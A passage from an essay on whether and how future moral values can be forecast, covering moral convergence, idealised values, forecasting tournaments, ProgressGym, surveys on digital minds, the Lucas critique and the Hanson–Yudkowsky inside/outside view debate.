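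Stuart's other prediction, that better meat substitutes would encourage vegetarianism, avoids the problem. Cheap substitutes make it easier to act on a moral view, so people's behaviour could follow a predictable trend in prices without any new evidence about animals. Moral opinion also lacks the mechanism that makes share prices unpredictable. A trader who acts early on a good forecast makes money, while someone who gives up meat twenty years before everyone else makes a sacrifice and gets no reward from the market. People can therefore foresee a moral change and still put it off.

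A commenter who appears to be Hal Finney accepted Hanson's argument and concluded that if moral trends have predictive value, morality is not rational. Another commenter replied that this follows only if morality is just what society approves of. A predictable trend may show that people form their moral opinions irrationally, but moral questions could still have right answers.

Trends in public opinion do look more predictable than share prices. In the surveys that Strimling and colleagues analysed, an issue's earlier rate of change and the balance of arguments both helped predict its later rate of change. Most of these arguments were already familiar, since participants on both sides of an issue could say which reasons each side would give. Rational people would already have taken them into account. It is more likely that people are slow to be persuaded by arguments they know, or that their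 circumstances are changing. So a meat-eater who sees opinion moving against her has to find out why it is moving before she treats the trend as evidence that she is wrong.

### Do informed people end up in the same place?

Information could still give morality a long-run direction if careful reasoning leads everyone to the same conclusions and most people have not finished reasoning. This idea has two main versions. Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, so better reasoners might discover them, much as scientists discover facts about nature. Others think there are no such truths, but that people are similar enough to agree if they reflect for long enough.

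In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) examine whether most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to act on it. They call this "WAM-convergence", for widespread, accurate and motivational, and think it unlikely even under fairly good conditions. A forecaster who only wants to describe future morality needs to know where convergence will lead, whether or not it leads to the correct view.

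People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement is weak evidence about the distant future, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying preferences matters can both support curing a disease. Once technology lets them design whole lives around their theories, the first might create undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, which the second might think almost worthless.

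People have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more. Two walkers who set off from the same place in directions ten degrees apart are less than two metres apart after ten metres but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Some present agreement may just reflect pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

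Past moral progress is not much better evidence, since people who got their values from a historical process will naturally think it led somewhere good. Liberal values might have spread because particular countries industrialised first and won particular wars, because those values suited industrial economies, or because trade rewarded conformity. None of these causes has to continue. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that past reforms also depended on people who could protest and strike on their own behalf, which chickens cannot do.

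If moral realism is true, people might discover the truth and still not act on it. Some philosophers think that believing an act to be wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people might avoid learning moral truths that would call for large sacrifices. If people can instead hold a moral belief without any motive to act on it, a whole society could agree on what is right and carry on as before. When a reader suggested that greater intelligence would correct misplaced moral confidence, the authors replied on Forethought's newsletter that people might still not act on the right views.

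Greater wealth might make people more willing to help others, because they run out of selfish uses for money sooner than they run out of others to help. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this seriously but point out that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. People could also spend any amount of wealth on themselves, for instance by collecting galaxies.

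If there are no moral truths, people who reflect have too little to guide them to the same view. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximise pleasure minus suffering, would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences were best and which physical structures produced them most efficiently. Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) suggests that some normative claims cannot be analysed using facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that humans, aliens and AIs might all largely agree, or hardly any of them might. They think it less plausible that humans would agree only with each other, because shared human preferences are too vague to settle the details.

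This conclusion is more relevant to the best possible future than to most moral forecasts. Their standard is demanding because they think a small moral mistake could waste most of the future's value. People could fail that standard and still agree that slavery and torture are wrong. Shared human preferences might be enough to settle many questions a pollster would ask, even if they could never settle which experience is the best in the universe.

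People who never agree could also make deals. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine most people turning the Milky Way into an ordinary utopia while a utilitarian minority takes the other galaxies. To predict such a deal, a forecaster would need to know how much power each group had when they bargained, and whether any group could extort concessions by threatening to do things the others found terrible. In an interview with Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill argued against aiming at any specific utopia, because locking in today's best guess could make its mistakes permanent.

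In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) puts more hope in AI. He is Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought. He guesses that superintelligent AIs built to reflect on morality would find the moral truth if there is one. If there isn't, they could act like a parliament representing the views people would reach after ideal reflection, where a view held by 30% of people would get 30% of the seats. But he expects that people left to themselves would ignore much of what such AIs told them. His prediction about people is therefore similar to that of Forethought's sceptics, and he differs from them mainly in thinking that the AIs should make the decisions.

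Some people think that AI already provides evidence of convergence. In the online debate *Dialogue*, the AI researcher known as Davidad argues that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good and no longer merely mirror human values. If minds with very different origins independently reached the same morality, that would be strong evidence. But language models do not have independent starting points, because they learn from human writing and their makers train them to behave well.

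### Predicting values and idealising them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what the people who exist now would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

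In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain why someone might want such an indirect method. They imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce whatever moral principles it receives, exactly as stated and throughout the universe. A genie told to maximise pleasure would fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can repeat one intensely pleasant experience, and one told to minimise human suffering would painlessly kill everyone. They conclude that nobody has yet found a moral theory that is safe to enforce in this way, and recommend theories based on what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

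Idealising people's values is different from predicting them. A Roman slaveholder might have rejected slavery if he had known all the facts and thought about them for long enough. That rejection would be part of his idealised values, but a forecast for the next century should have predicted that slavery would continue, as it did for centuries. Coherent extrapolated volition would become a forecast only if people went through something like the ideal process and acted on the result, or if someone built a machine to act on it for them.

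People may not want to follow their idealised selves. Bentham's Bulldog argues that they have reason to, just as you should refuse a drink now if you would refuse it on learning that it was poisoned. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) gives a harder case, in which an AI simulates your future reflection and reports that you would come to value making as much as possible of a particular crystalline structure. You don't value this now, and the report doesn't make you value it.

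The poison and the crystals differ in how far the idealised wish is from the present one. Yudkowsky called this "distance", meaning how hard it would be to explain your idealised wish to your present self. The drinker already wants to live and only lacks a fact. A forecaster can be fairly confident that people will accept information that serves their existing aims, but much less confident that they will adopt an aim because a wiser version of themselves would have it.

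The difference also affects how soon morality might change. In 2018, MacAskill imagined a "long reflection" in which ten billion people might debate moral questions for 10,000 years, but by 2026 some people in the field took seriously the idea that AI could shorten this to weeks or months. Torges thinks AI can greatly speed up learning, but that changing one's values takes experience and practice on the timescale of a human life. If he is right, morality could lag far behind knowledge in a society where machines make most of the discoveries. People willing to let technology rewrite their motives might change faster, though Torges would presumably ask who had chosen the new motives.

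### Betting on where moral progress leads

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wants people to act now on their best guess about where moral progress is going. In 2022 he looked for "future-proof ethics", an ethical system whose decisions would still look good after much more progress. He argues that ordinary moral sense has a terrible record. People mostly absorb it from those around them, and people relying on it once accepted slavery, wife-beating and lynching. Present-day moral sense comes from the same process, so it probably has serious faults too.

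Karnofsky's candidate has three parts. He wants to derive moral judgements from a few principles that people have examined closely, because a gut reaction to a particular case is more likely to reflect prejudice or convenience. He also adopts what he calls thin utilitarianism, which gives every benefit and harm a consistent weight. If saving a life has weight $L$ and sparing someone a speck of dust in the eye has weight $s$, then sparing $N$ people the speck is better whenever

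$$N > \frac{L}{s}$$

He bases this on work by the economist John Harsanyi, which he reads as showing that an ethics built on other people's needs and wants leads to some form of utilitarianism. The last part is sentientism, the view that any being that can feel pleasure or suffering counts morally, including animals and perhaps some machines.

His historical evidence is Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who died in 1832. Bentham supported equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery, the decriminalisation of homosexual acts and better treatment of animals long before most of these causes became popular.

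This applies Hanson's argument in practice. Someone who can foresee what better-informed people will think, and would defer to them, should adopt that view now. Karnofsky defers only partly, compromising between this system and common sense and keeping ordinary rules against deceiving people and breaking promises.

Bentham's record is weaker evidence because people chose him as an example after seeing which of his views had spread. He also wanted a private company to run a national network of workhouses and to have the power to detain beggars, a proposal few people now admire. A fair comparison would list everything Bentham and his contemporaries recommended and count how many of each person's views later spread.

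Some changes have gone against utilitarian ideas. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that total utilitarians, who count each additional happy life as a gain, might see the move to smaller families as an enormous loss. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the country would now have over a billion people. Thin utilitarianism does not commit Karnofsky to this view, but it gives him no prediction about one of the largest moral changes of the last two centuries. Bentham's concern for animals has gained supporters, yet people now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, which did not exist in 1900.

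Karnofsky's system also assumes that people will keep extending moral concern to beings that cannot demand it. In the 2008 Overcoming Bias thread, one commenter doubted that software would get rights until it could fight for them, physically or politically. Another replied that campaigners were winning better conditions for farm animals, which cannot fight for their rights either. So sympathy can achieve something without pressure from the victims, though the growth in factory farming suggests that it achieves much less when cheap food is at stake.

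Future generations may not care much about consistency either. Bentham's Bulldog considers people who would rather not remove every contradiction from their morals, just as they don't expect their tastes in food to follow a few principles. If most people stay like this, a carefully derived moral system could remain a minority view however good its arguments are.

Karnofsky could answer many of these objections by saying that he is describing a future with a lot of moral progress, whether or not it arrives. But then a society that rejected his principles would not count against them, because he could say it had not progressed enough. To test them as a forecast, he would have to say which principles he expects most people to accept, and by when.

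## How have forecasters handled questions about future values?

Karnofsky's principles would become a forecast if he said who would accept them and by when. Other people have made dated predictions about social change, and researchers have scored some of them. Few of these predictions concern morality directly, and none of the scored ones concerns a transformed society. The scored predictions still give some idea of how far ahead people can predict and which methods help.

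### A year of social change

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments in which teams of researchers predicted twelve monthly measures of American life. Six measures covered party support, political polarisation, life satisfaction and the emotions people expressed on Twitter. The other six came from Project Implicit and are closer to moral attitudes. They covered bias against African Americans, bias against Asian Americans, and stereotypes about women and careers, with one measure of each based on direct questions and one based on reaction times.

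In May 2020, 86 teams received data from January 2017 to March 2020 and forecast the next twelve months. In November, 120 teams with more recent data forecast the next six. The organisers divided each forecast's average error by the average change from one month to the next in the earlier data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left|y_{T+j}-\hat y_{T+j}\right|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-1}\right|}$$

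Here $T$ is the number of months of past data and $h$ is the number of months forecast. If a measure usually moved by 0.02 a month and a team's forecasts were off by 0.06 on average, the team's score would be 3. Lower scores are better.

This puts different measures on one scale, but it penalises forecasts made many months ahead, since errors can build up. A fairer comparison is with three simple methods that the organisers ran on the same data: the historical average, a random walk and a straight line. In the first tournament, the teams clearly beat all three methods on only one of the twelve measures, the direct questions about women and careers. In the second, they clearly beat all three on five, all measures of bias.

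The organisers also gave the first tournament's data to 802 members of the public. The scientists did better than the public on four measures, but the two groups did not differ significantly overall.

The teams did badly at forecasting bias against African Americans in the first tournament, expecting more of it than the later data showed. The organisers speculate that George Floyd's death changed racial attitudes just after the tournament began. By November the teams had data from that summer, and they beat all three simple methods on both measures of this bias. So they missed the shift but could forecast fairly well once they had seen it, which is of little help to someone who wants to predict the shift itself.

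In the first tournament, the more distant months were easier to forecast. The average score, where lower is better, was 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the last six. Many measures had jumped when the pandemic started and then began to return to their earlier levels. This is a small example of Bostrom's point that the further future can be easier to predict when events tend to return to a known level.

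About 42% of the tournament's first-round forecasts relied only on theory or intuition, and these were no more accurate than the public's. Forecasts that used past data did better, and forecasts without data did not beat them on any measure. Simple statistical models were more accurate than complicated ones. Forecasters' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, though teams whose members had published on a topic did slightly better on it.

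These results are evidence against analysis that ignores past data. They are weaker evidence against analysis in general, because the organisers grouped explicit theories with gut feelings. The organisers also point out that social scientists mostly study individuals and small groups, often in laboratories, and that the effects they find may not apply to a whole country. The argument forecast by Strimling and colleagues combined a theory with old survey data, and it did at least as well as extending trends.

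### Twenty-five years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected much longer forecasts. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock chose countries where change was unlikely but conceivable, so forecasters earned no credit for obvious predictions, such as that Iceland would not build a bomb. Nobody could score the 1997 group's 25-year forecasts until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how the forecasts from both groups turned out.

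The researchers used the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability $f$, and $x$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$(f-x)^2$$

A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If change occurs in a share $p$ of cases, a forecaster who always predicts no change will average $p$, while one who always gives the base rate, $p$, will average $p(1-p)$.

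| Question | Changes | No change | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
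| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate forecast had an unfair advantage because it used frequencies that nobody knew until the period was over. People still beat it over 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened and 9% to changes that didn't. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other well-educated forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb follow from much better-defined principles than the causes of secession.

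This is good evidence against the strongest kind of scepticism, which holds that nobody can say anything useful about events 25 years away. But there isn't much of it, since all the nuclear changes came from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), two of which appeared in both years' questions. The researchers also admit that they made success more likely by asking fairly easy questions in a calm period.

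Some moral questions have the same form as questions about nuclear weapons and borders. A country's law on the death penalty or assisted dying changes rarely, and anyone can look up whether it has changed. A 25-year tournament on which countries will change such laws would test moral forecasting much more directly. But it would test forecasts about institutions rather than private beliefs, and a government can abolish the death penalty while most voters still support it.

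Forecasters would also have to raise their probabilities properly as the period gets longer. If a country has a 10% chance of changing a law in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

$$1-0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

Most of Tetlock's forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their figures too little by this standard. The standard assumes a constant risk, so a forecaster with a reason to expect the risk to fall could sensibly give a lower figure.

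### Nine centuries of text

No one can yet check a forecast of morality several centuries from now, but a researcher could try to predict the morality of one past century from that of earlier centuries. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests along these lines in *ProgressGym*. They worried that AI systems trained on present-day opinions would help entrench those opinions, and wanted systems that could learn how morality changes.

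Researchers gathered texts written between 1221 and 2022 and trained language models on the writing of each century, to stand in for the people of the time. They scored each model on 19 dimensions using about 5,100 questions about moral dilemmas, values and world views. Another model then learned from the historical models' preferences, one century after another. In the "follow" task, it scored well if its values matched those of the century it was learning from at the time. In the "predict" task, it scored higher for matching the values of later centuries.

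The researchers compared three ways of preparing for the next century. The simplest was to learn the latest preferences without extrapolating. First-order extrapolation extends the most recent change, while second-order extrapolation also extends the change in the rate of change. If support for some norm was 20%, 30% and 50% in three successive centuries, first-order extrapolation gives 70% for the next, because support last rose by 20 points. Second-order extrapolation gives 80%, because the rise grew from 10 points to 20 and would next be 30. In the experiment, the first-order method extrapolated one century ahead and the second-order method extrapolated two.

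They tried each method with two ways of training a model on preferences. RLHF first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, and DPO doesn't use one. The table shows the better result from two variants of each method on the "predict" task, where higher scores are better.

| Method | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No extrapolation | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| First-order extrapolation | 27.2 | 31.3 |
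| Second-order extrapolation | 29.5 | 30.1 |

More extrapolation improved predictions with RLHF but made them slightly worse with DPO, where the best overall result came from not extrapolating. First-order extrapolation, what most people mean by extending a trend, was not the best method on any task. Qiu and colleagues take this as a warning against trusting instinct about moral progress, but they call the results exploratory, and the training method made at least as much difference as the forecasting method.

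A more basic problem is that all the historical models started as versions of Llama 3, which had already been trained on a great deal of modern writing. A model meant to represent sixteenth-century values may therefore have kept some twenty-first-century ones, which would make later centuries easier to predict than they should be. The researchers themselves found that the models had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Nearly all the texts were also in English, and in most of those centuries few people could write books. A cleaner test would use a model trained only on text written before the date of its forecast.

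### Opinions about minds that may not exist

The forecasts that come closest to covering a transformed future are about digital minds. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) define these as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked only about digital minds that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people: 18 digital minds researchers, 18 people working on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

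The median participant gave a 20% chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems. That makes the starting condition of *The Age of Em* look less likely than another route to a society with digital minds.

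For the questions about public opinion, participants had to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040 and then describe the world ten years later. About 50 answered each question. The last column gives the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their answers, in percentage points.

| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|
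| Share of citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% | 27.5 |
| Share who think they should have basic protection from harm | 50% | 33.5 |
| Share who think they should also have civil rights, such as self-ownership | 30% | 25 |
| Chance that their rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% | 58.8 |

The 50% in the second row is the forecast share of citizens who will support protecting digital minds, not the probability that digital minds will be protected. Participants noted that many people condemn the conditions in factory farms but still buy the meat, so support for protecting digital minds might also have little effect.

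Participants agreed more about civil rights, which only a tenth of them expected most citizens to support. They hardly agreed at all about politics, where the middle half of the answers covered almost 59 percentage points, so reporting only the median would mostly hide the disagreement.

Participants' reasons mixed extrapolation with analysis. One was that protection from harm has often come before civil rights, so the same order seems likely again. Another was that people who profit from obedient digital workers will not want to free them. The median participant gave a 70% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would persistently claim to deserve civil rights, but some thought companies would train them not to. That training would mean the public heard fewer of the appeals that might change its mind.

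The sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously, since most participants had some connection with effective altruism, the forum LessWrong or AI safety. This may not have mattered much for the questions about timing, because a separate survey of 582 AI researchers gave similar dates. It could matter more for the questions about citizens, since people who find digital minds plausible may overestimate how easily others will. A study by Ladak and Caviola supports this worry. They asked members of the public to imagine that all the relevant experts were certain that some very human-like AI systems had experiences, and most people still doubted that the systems would experience much.

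Caviola and Saad could check one small part of the survey immediately, because they asked participants to guess how others in their field would answer the question about belief in digital minds. The average guess in every group was too low, by 3.6 to 8.4 percentage points, although none of these gaps was statistically significant. This shows that the participants knew their colleagues' views fairly well, but it is little evidence of how well they can predict the views of the public in the 2040s.

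The rest of the survey's forecasts may never be scored. They count ten years from the creation of the first digital mind, and participants pointed out that there is no reliable test for subjective experience in a machine. People could therefore disagree for decades about whether the ten years had begun.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a 2026 report, partly avoids this difficulty by counting a system as a digital mind if it has certain traits that seem to call for moral consideration or political protection. Someone could check for these traits without first settling what consciousness is. The report estimates future numbers from consumer demand and trends in computing power. It projects large numbers of digital minds in the coming decades but describes how large as hard to predict.

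Public opinion might also change before the first digital mind exists. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites several recent studies in which the public was increasingly ready to see existing AI as conscious, and argues that this could lead people to treat AI systems as mattering morally for their own sake, with or without scientific evidence. If so, forecasters may learn more by asking when most people will believe in digital minds than by asking what people will believe ten years after the first one.

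### Writing a question that can be scored

The question "Will people in 2050 think it is wrong to eat meat?" would be hard to settle because it doesn't specify which people, how many, or whether they must stop eating meat. A better question would name a survey, its exact wording and a threshold, such as whether more than half of American adults will tell Gallup in 2050 that eating meat is morally wrong.

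Tetlock and colleagues use what they call the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. They concede that some of their own questions are open to dispute, including when a country counts as a declared nuclear power.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that old long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to assess, and that even a precise one can be impossible to check if nobody still measures the relevant quantity reliably. Gallup, for example, might stop asking about meat, or might not exist in 2050. Even a survey that continues can change its methods, as the General Social Survey did during the pandemic. A careful question writer would specify in advance how to handle such cases, for instance by naming a second survey.

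A question this precise may no longer measure what the forecaster cares about. If cheap artificial meat replaced meat from slaughtered animals, people in 2050 might tell Gallup that eating meat is fine while thinking the slaughterhouses of 2026 were monstrous. Several narrow questions about the same change would give a better picture than one.

Forecasters already have fairly precise questions about some conditions for a transformed future. On the prediction platform Metaculus, the median date for the announcement of the first general AI system moved 22 years earlier, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. A moral prediction that depends on such a system but is tied to a calendar year is subject to the same uncertainty about the date. It would be better to ask separately when the technology will arrive and what moral change will follow.

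### How much a good record proves

Suppose that a moral upheaval has a 5% chance of happening each year. One forecaster correctly gives it 5% every year and another gives it 1%. In a quiet year the second forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.0001 against 0.0025. The chance of twenty quiet years in a row is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The worse forecaster therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of having the better record after twenty years. People who expect things to continue as before score well on short-range forecasts until things change.

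In Tetlock's data, nuclear specialists in 1997 gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, while the other forecasters gave it 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. The researchers calculated that if there had been a war before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the rest. Nobody knows whether the real risk was closer to 5% or 13%, because there was only one outcome to observe. Similarly, if a forecaster had spent thirty years successfully predicting that no technology would overturn ordinary morality, nobody would know how likely that change had really been.

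The researchers also fitted curves to the decline in accuracy between 5-year and 25-year forecasts, and extended them. On these curves, border forecasters looking a little more than fifty years ahead would do no better than giving every question a 50% chance, while nuclear specialists would still do better at a hundred years. This extrapolation depends on the causes of the forecasters' skill lasting. Giving every question a 50% chance is also a very poor strategy when change is rare, so beating it at a hundred years would be a modest achievement.

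A bad short-range record doesn't prove a theory wrong about the long run either. The theory that prosperity slowly makes people more tolerant could be correct and still predict less accurately than a random walk over six months, because monthly results mostly reflect news and sampling error. The Forecasting Collaborative's results are a good reason to distrust social scientists' predictions of bias a few months ahead, but we can learn much less from them about how wealth or technology will affect morality over a century.

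Scoring the parts of a forecast separately helps show what each forecaster got right. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both gave an 18% chance that North Korea would have nuclear weapons by 2007. The first thought the state had a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did, while the second thought it had a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it did. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so the first was right about the bomb and the second about survival, but their overall scores would be identical.

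Forecasts about a transformed future have the same two parts, and the moral part can sometimes be tested early. Caviola and Saad recommend adding short-term questions to surveys like theirs, such as whether the rights of digital minds will matter in politics within two years. Researchers could also ask forecasters how opinions will change among people who already have close relationships with AI companions, and check the answers within a few years. Those people chose these relationships, so their opinions might be a poor guide to everyone else's. But a forecaster who could not predict how their opinions would change would have little reason to be confident in predictions about a whole society.

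## When should analysis replace extrapolation?

A model can forecast well for years and still fail as soon as conditions change. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas explained how this happens in economics. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is the closest thing forecasters have to a general theory of when trends fail.

### The Lucas critique

Lucas was writing about the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Such a model predicts the next state of the economy, $y_{t+1}$, from its present state $y_t$, the government's actions $x_t$ and random shocks $e_t$:

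$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is a set of numbers describing how people respond, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. Economists estimated $\theta$ from past data, then compared policies by changing $x_t$ while holding $\theta$ fixed. Lucas objected that people's responses depend partly on what they expect the government to do. If $\lambda$ is the government's policy rule, the equation should contain $\theta(\lambda)$, because changing the rule also changes the responses.

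One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the finding that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Many economists took it to mean that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's model, sellers see their own price but not the general price level. When prices rise more than they expected, they partly mistake this for stronger demand for their own goods and produce more. With inflation $\pi$ and expected inflation $\pi^e$,

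$$\text{output} = \text{trend} + b\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.5. If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, output is 1% above trend. An economist who watches inflation vary around 2% will find a reliable link between inflation and output. But if the government holds inflation at 4%, people come to expect 4% and output returns to trend.

The size of the response can change too. In the model, $b$ is proportional to

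$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of prices between markets and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of unexpected movements in the general price level. If $\sigma^2$ rises from a quarter of $\tau^2$ to the same size, this fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Sellers have learned that a rise in their own price often means only that all prices have risen.

Companies' expectations can greatly change a policy's effect. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit might have about seven times as much effect if companies expected it to be brief as it would if they thought it permanent, because they would hurry to use it. Under more realistic assumptions, he put the figure at about 4.5 times.

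Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts. Economists kept revising their estimates as new data came in, so the models could track a slowly changing economy. But if the parameters $\theta$ drift at random, a model's errors can be small over the next few quarters and still grow without limit in the long run. Accurate short-term forecasts are therefore no evidence that the model would be right about a new policy.

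The usual remedy is to model whatever stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and available technology, and work out their behaviour from that. But Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports an argument that this approach, which Lucas and Thomas Sargent favour, is itself open to the Lucas critique. Grossman's solution is to model the government's choices as well.

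### What stays fixed in a moral trend?

Suppose that young adults are more tolerant of some practice than their grandparents, and that everyone keeps the same opinion for life. If a share $r$ of the adult population is replaced each year, and $g$ is the gap in support between the new adults and those who die, support rises each year by

$$\Delta = r\,g$$

With $r$ at 2% and a gap of 40 percentage points, support rises by 0.8 points a year. If medicine greatly extends life and $r$ falls to 0.2%, support rises by only 0.08 points a year, although nobody has become less tolerant. Extrapolating the old trend would then overestimate the rate of change tenfold. A forecaster who knew the mechanism could correct the forecast as soon as death rates fell.

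The argument-based forecast that Strimling and colleagues tested has a similar weakness. Their model implies that if people in a wholly liberal population began to hear each other's arguments half as often, opinion would change half as fast. A forecaster who relied on the speed estimated from recent decades would then overestimate the pace of change, even if the theory of persuasion were right.

Lucas's remedy is harder to apply to a transformed future. Economists can often treat preferences and technology as fixed while they study a change in tax policy. Someone forecasting the morality of a transformed society can't hold either fixed, because they assume technology will change and are trying to find out what people will prefer. They can still hold a few things fixed, mainly limits on resources, the arithmetic of growth, and strategies that would benefit almost any agent. A forecaster can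 build a theory on these, but its conclusions will usually be vague.

### Past cases or underlying causes?

Forecasters who take the "outside view" predict from similar past cases, while those who take the "inside view" predict from the details of the case itself. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of predicting how long a team will take to design a curriculum. One can find out how long earlier teams took to do similar work (the outside view) or study this team and its plans (the inside view). The outside view tends to be more accurate for such tasks, because people become too optimistic when they picture the details of their own plans.

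In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to view machine intelligence. Hanson counted perhaps four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He noted in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, that each jump took much less time than a doubling had taken at the previous growth rate. He concluded that another jump could well come within a century, take a few years at most, and leave the economy doubling every week to every month.

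Yudkowsky replied in *The Weak Inside View* that the best method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because they know precisely how each part behaves. For a software project that resembles hundreds of others, it is better to look at how long those took. He thought that both methods fail when the underlying causes change, and that forecasters can then draw only loose conclusions from the causes, where the evidence strongly favors one answer.

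His main example was Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that the engineers then become software running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on:

$$18 + 9 + 4.5 + \dots = 36 \text{ months}$$

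By this calculation, computers become infinitely fast after three years. Yudkowsky says in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that nobody has to believe this figure. He argues that faster engineers should make faster progress, and that simply extending the old curve assumes they would not.

Yudkowsky's strongest objection to Hanson is that analogies stop being useful when a new case is too unlike past ones. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, had already argued that an outside view needs cases that are almost independent draws from the same distribution, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the obvious precedent for the singularity was Moore's law, while Hanson thought it was farming and industry. An online commenter preferred "beliefs in coming of a new world", which he said had a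 success rate of 0%. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". If everyone finds a different precedent obvious, the new case is probably too different from all of them.

Hanson replied, with good reason, that untested theories mislead. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, he argues that inventing a new theory is far too easy, so people should test theories where they know a lot before applying them where they know little. His own concepts came from the study of economic growth, where many researchers had spent decades comparing them with data, while Yudkowsky had worked out many of his concepts himself.

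Hanson also rejected the contrast between shallow analogies and deep causes. Every comparison includes some features and leaves out others, and whether it is good depends on its purpose. Comparing a hammer with a mask by colour and texture is sensible for someone decorating a wall but useless for someone packing a toolkit.

Yudkowsky answered that past data seldom single out one theory. He gave the example of a growth model in which researchers produce new ideas by combining old ones. It fits the data, but so does any model in which there are more ideas than people to explore them. He also complained that Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers left out the possibility of these workers thinking faster than humans. Hanson replied that the simplest models combine the number, speed and training of workers into a single quantity. That is normal practice in economics, but a poor defence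 if speed will change most.

Hanson conceded a 25–50% chance that his series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before. In *Parsing The Parable*, he writes that the two views are typically of about equal value. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not think of a historical case in which a rough argument from causes had competed with a trend extended across a change in those causes. The forecaster of 1700 is close to such a case, but had no theory to set against the trend.

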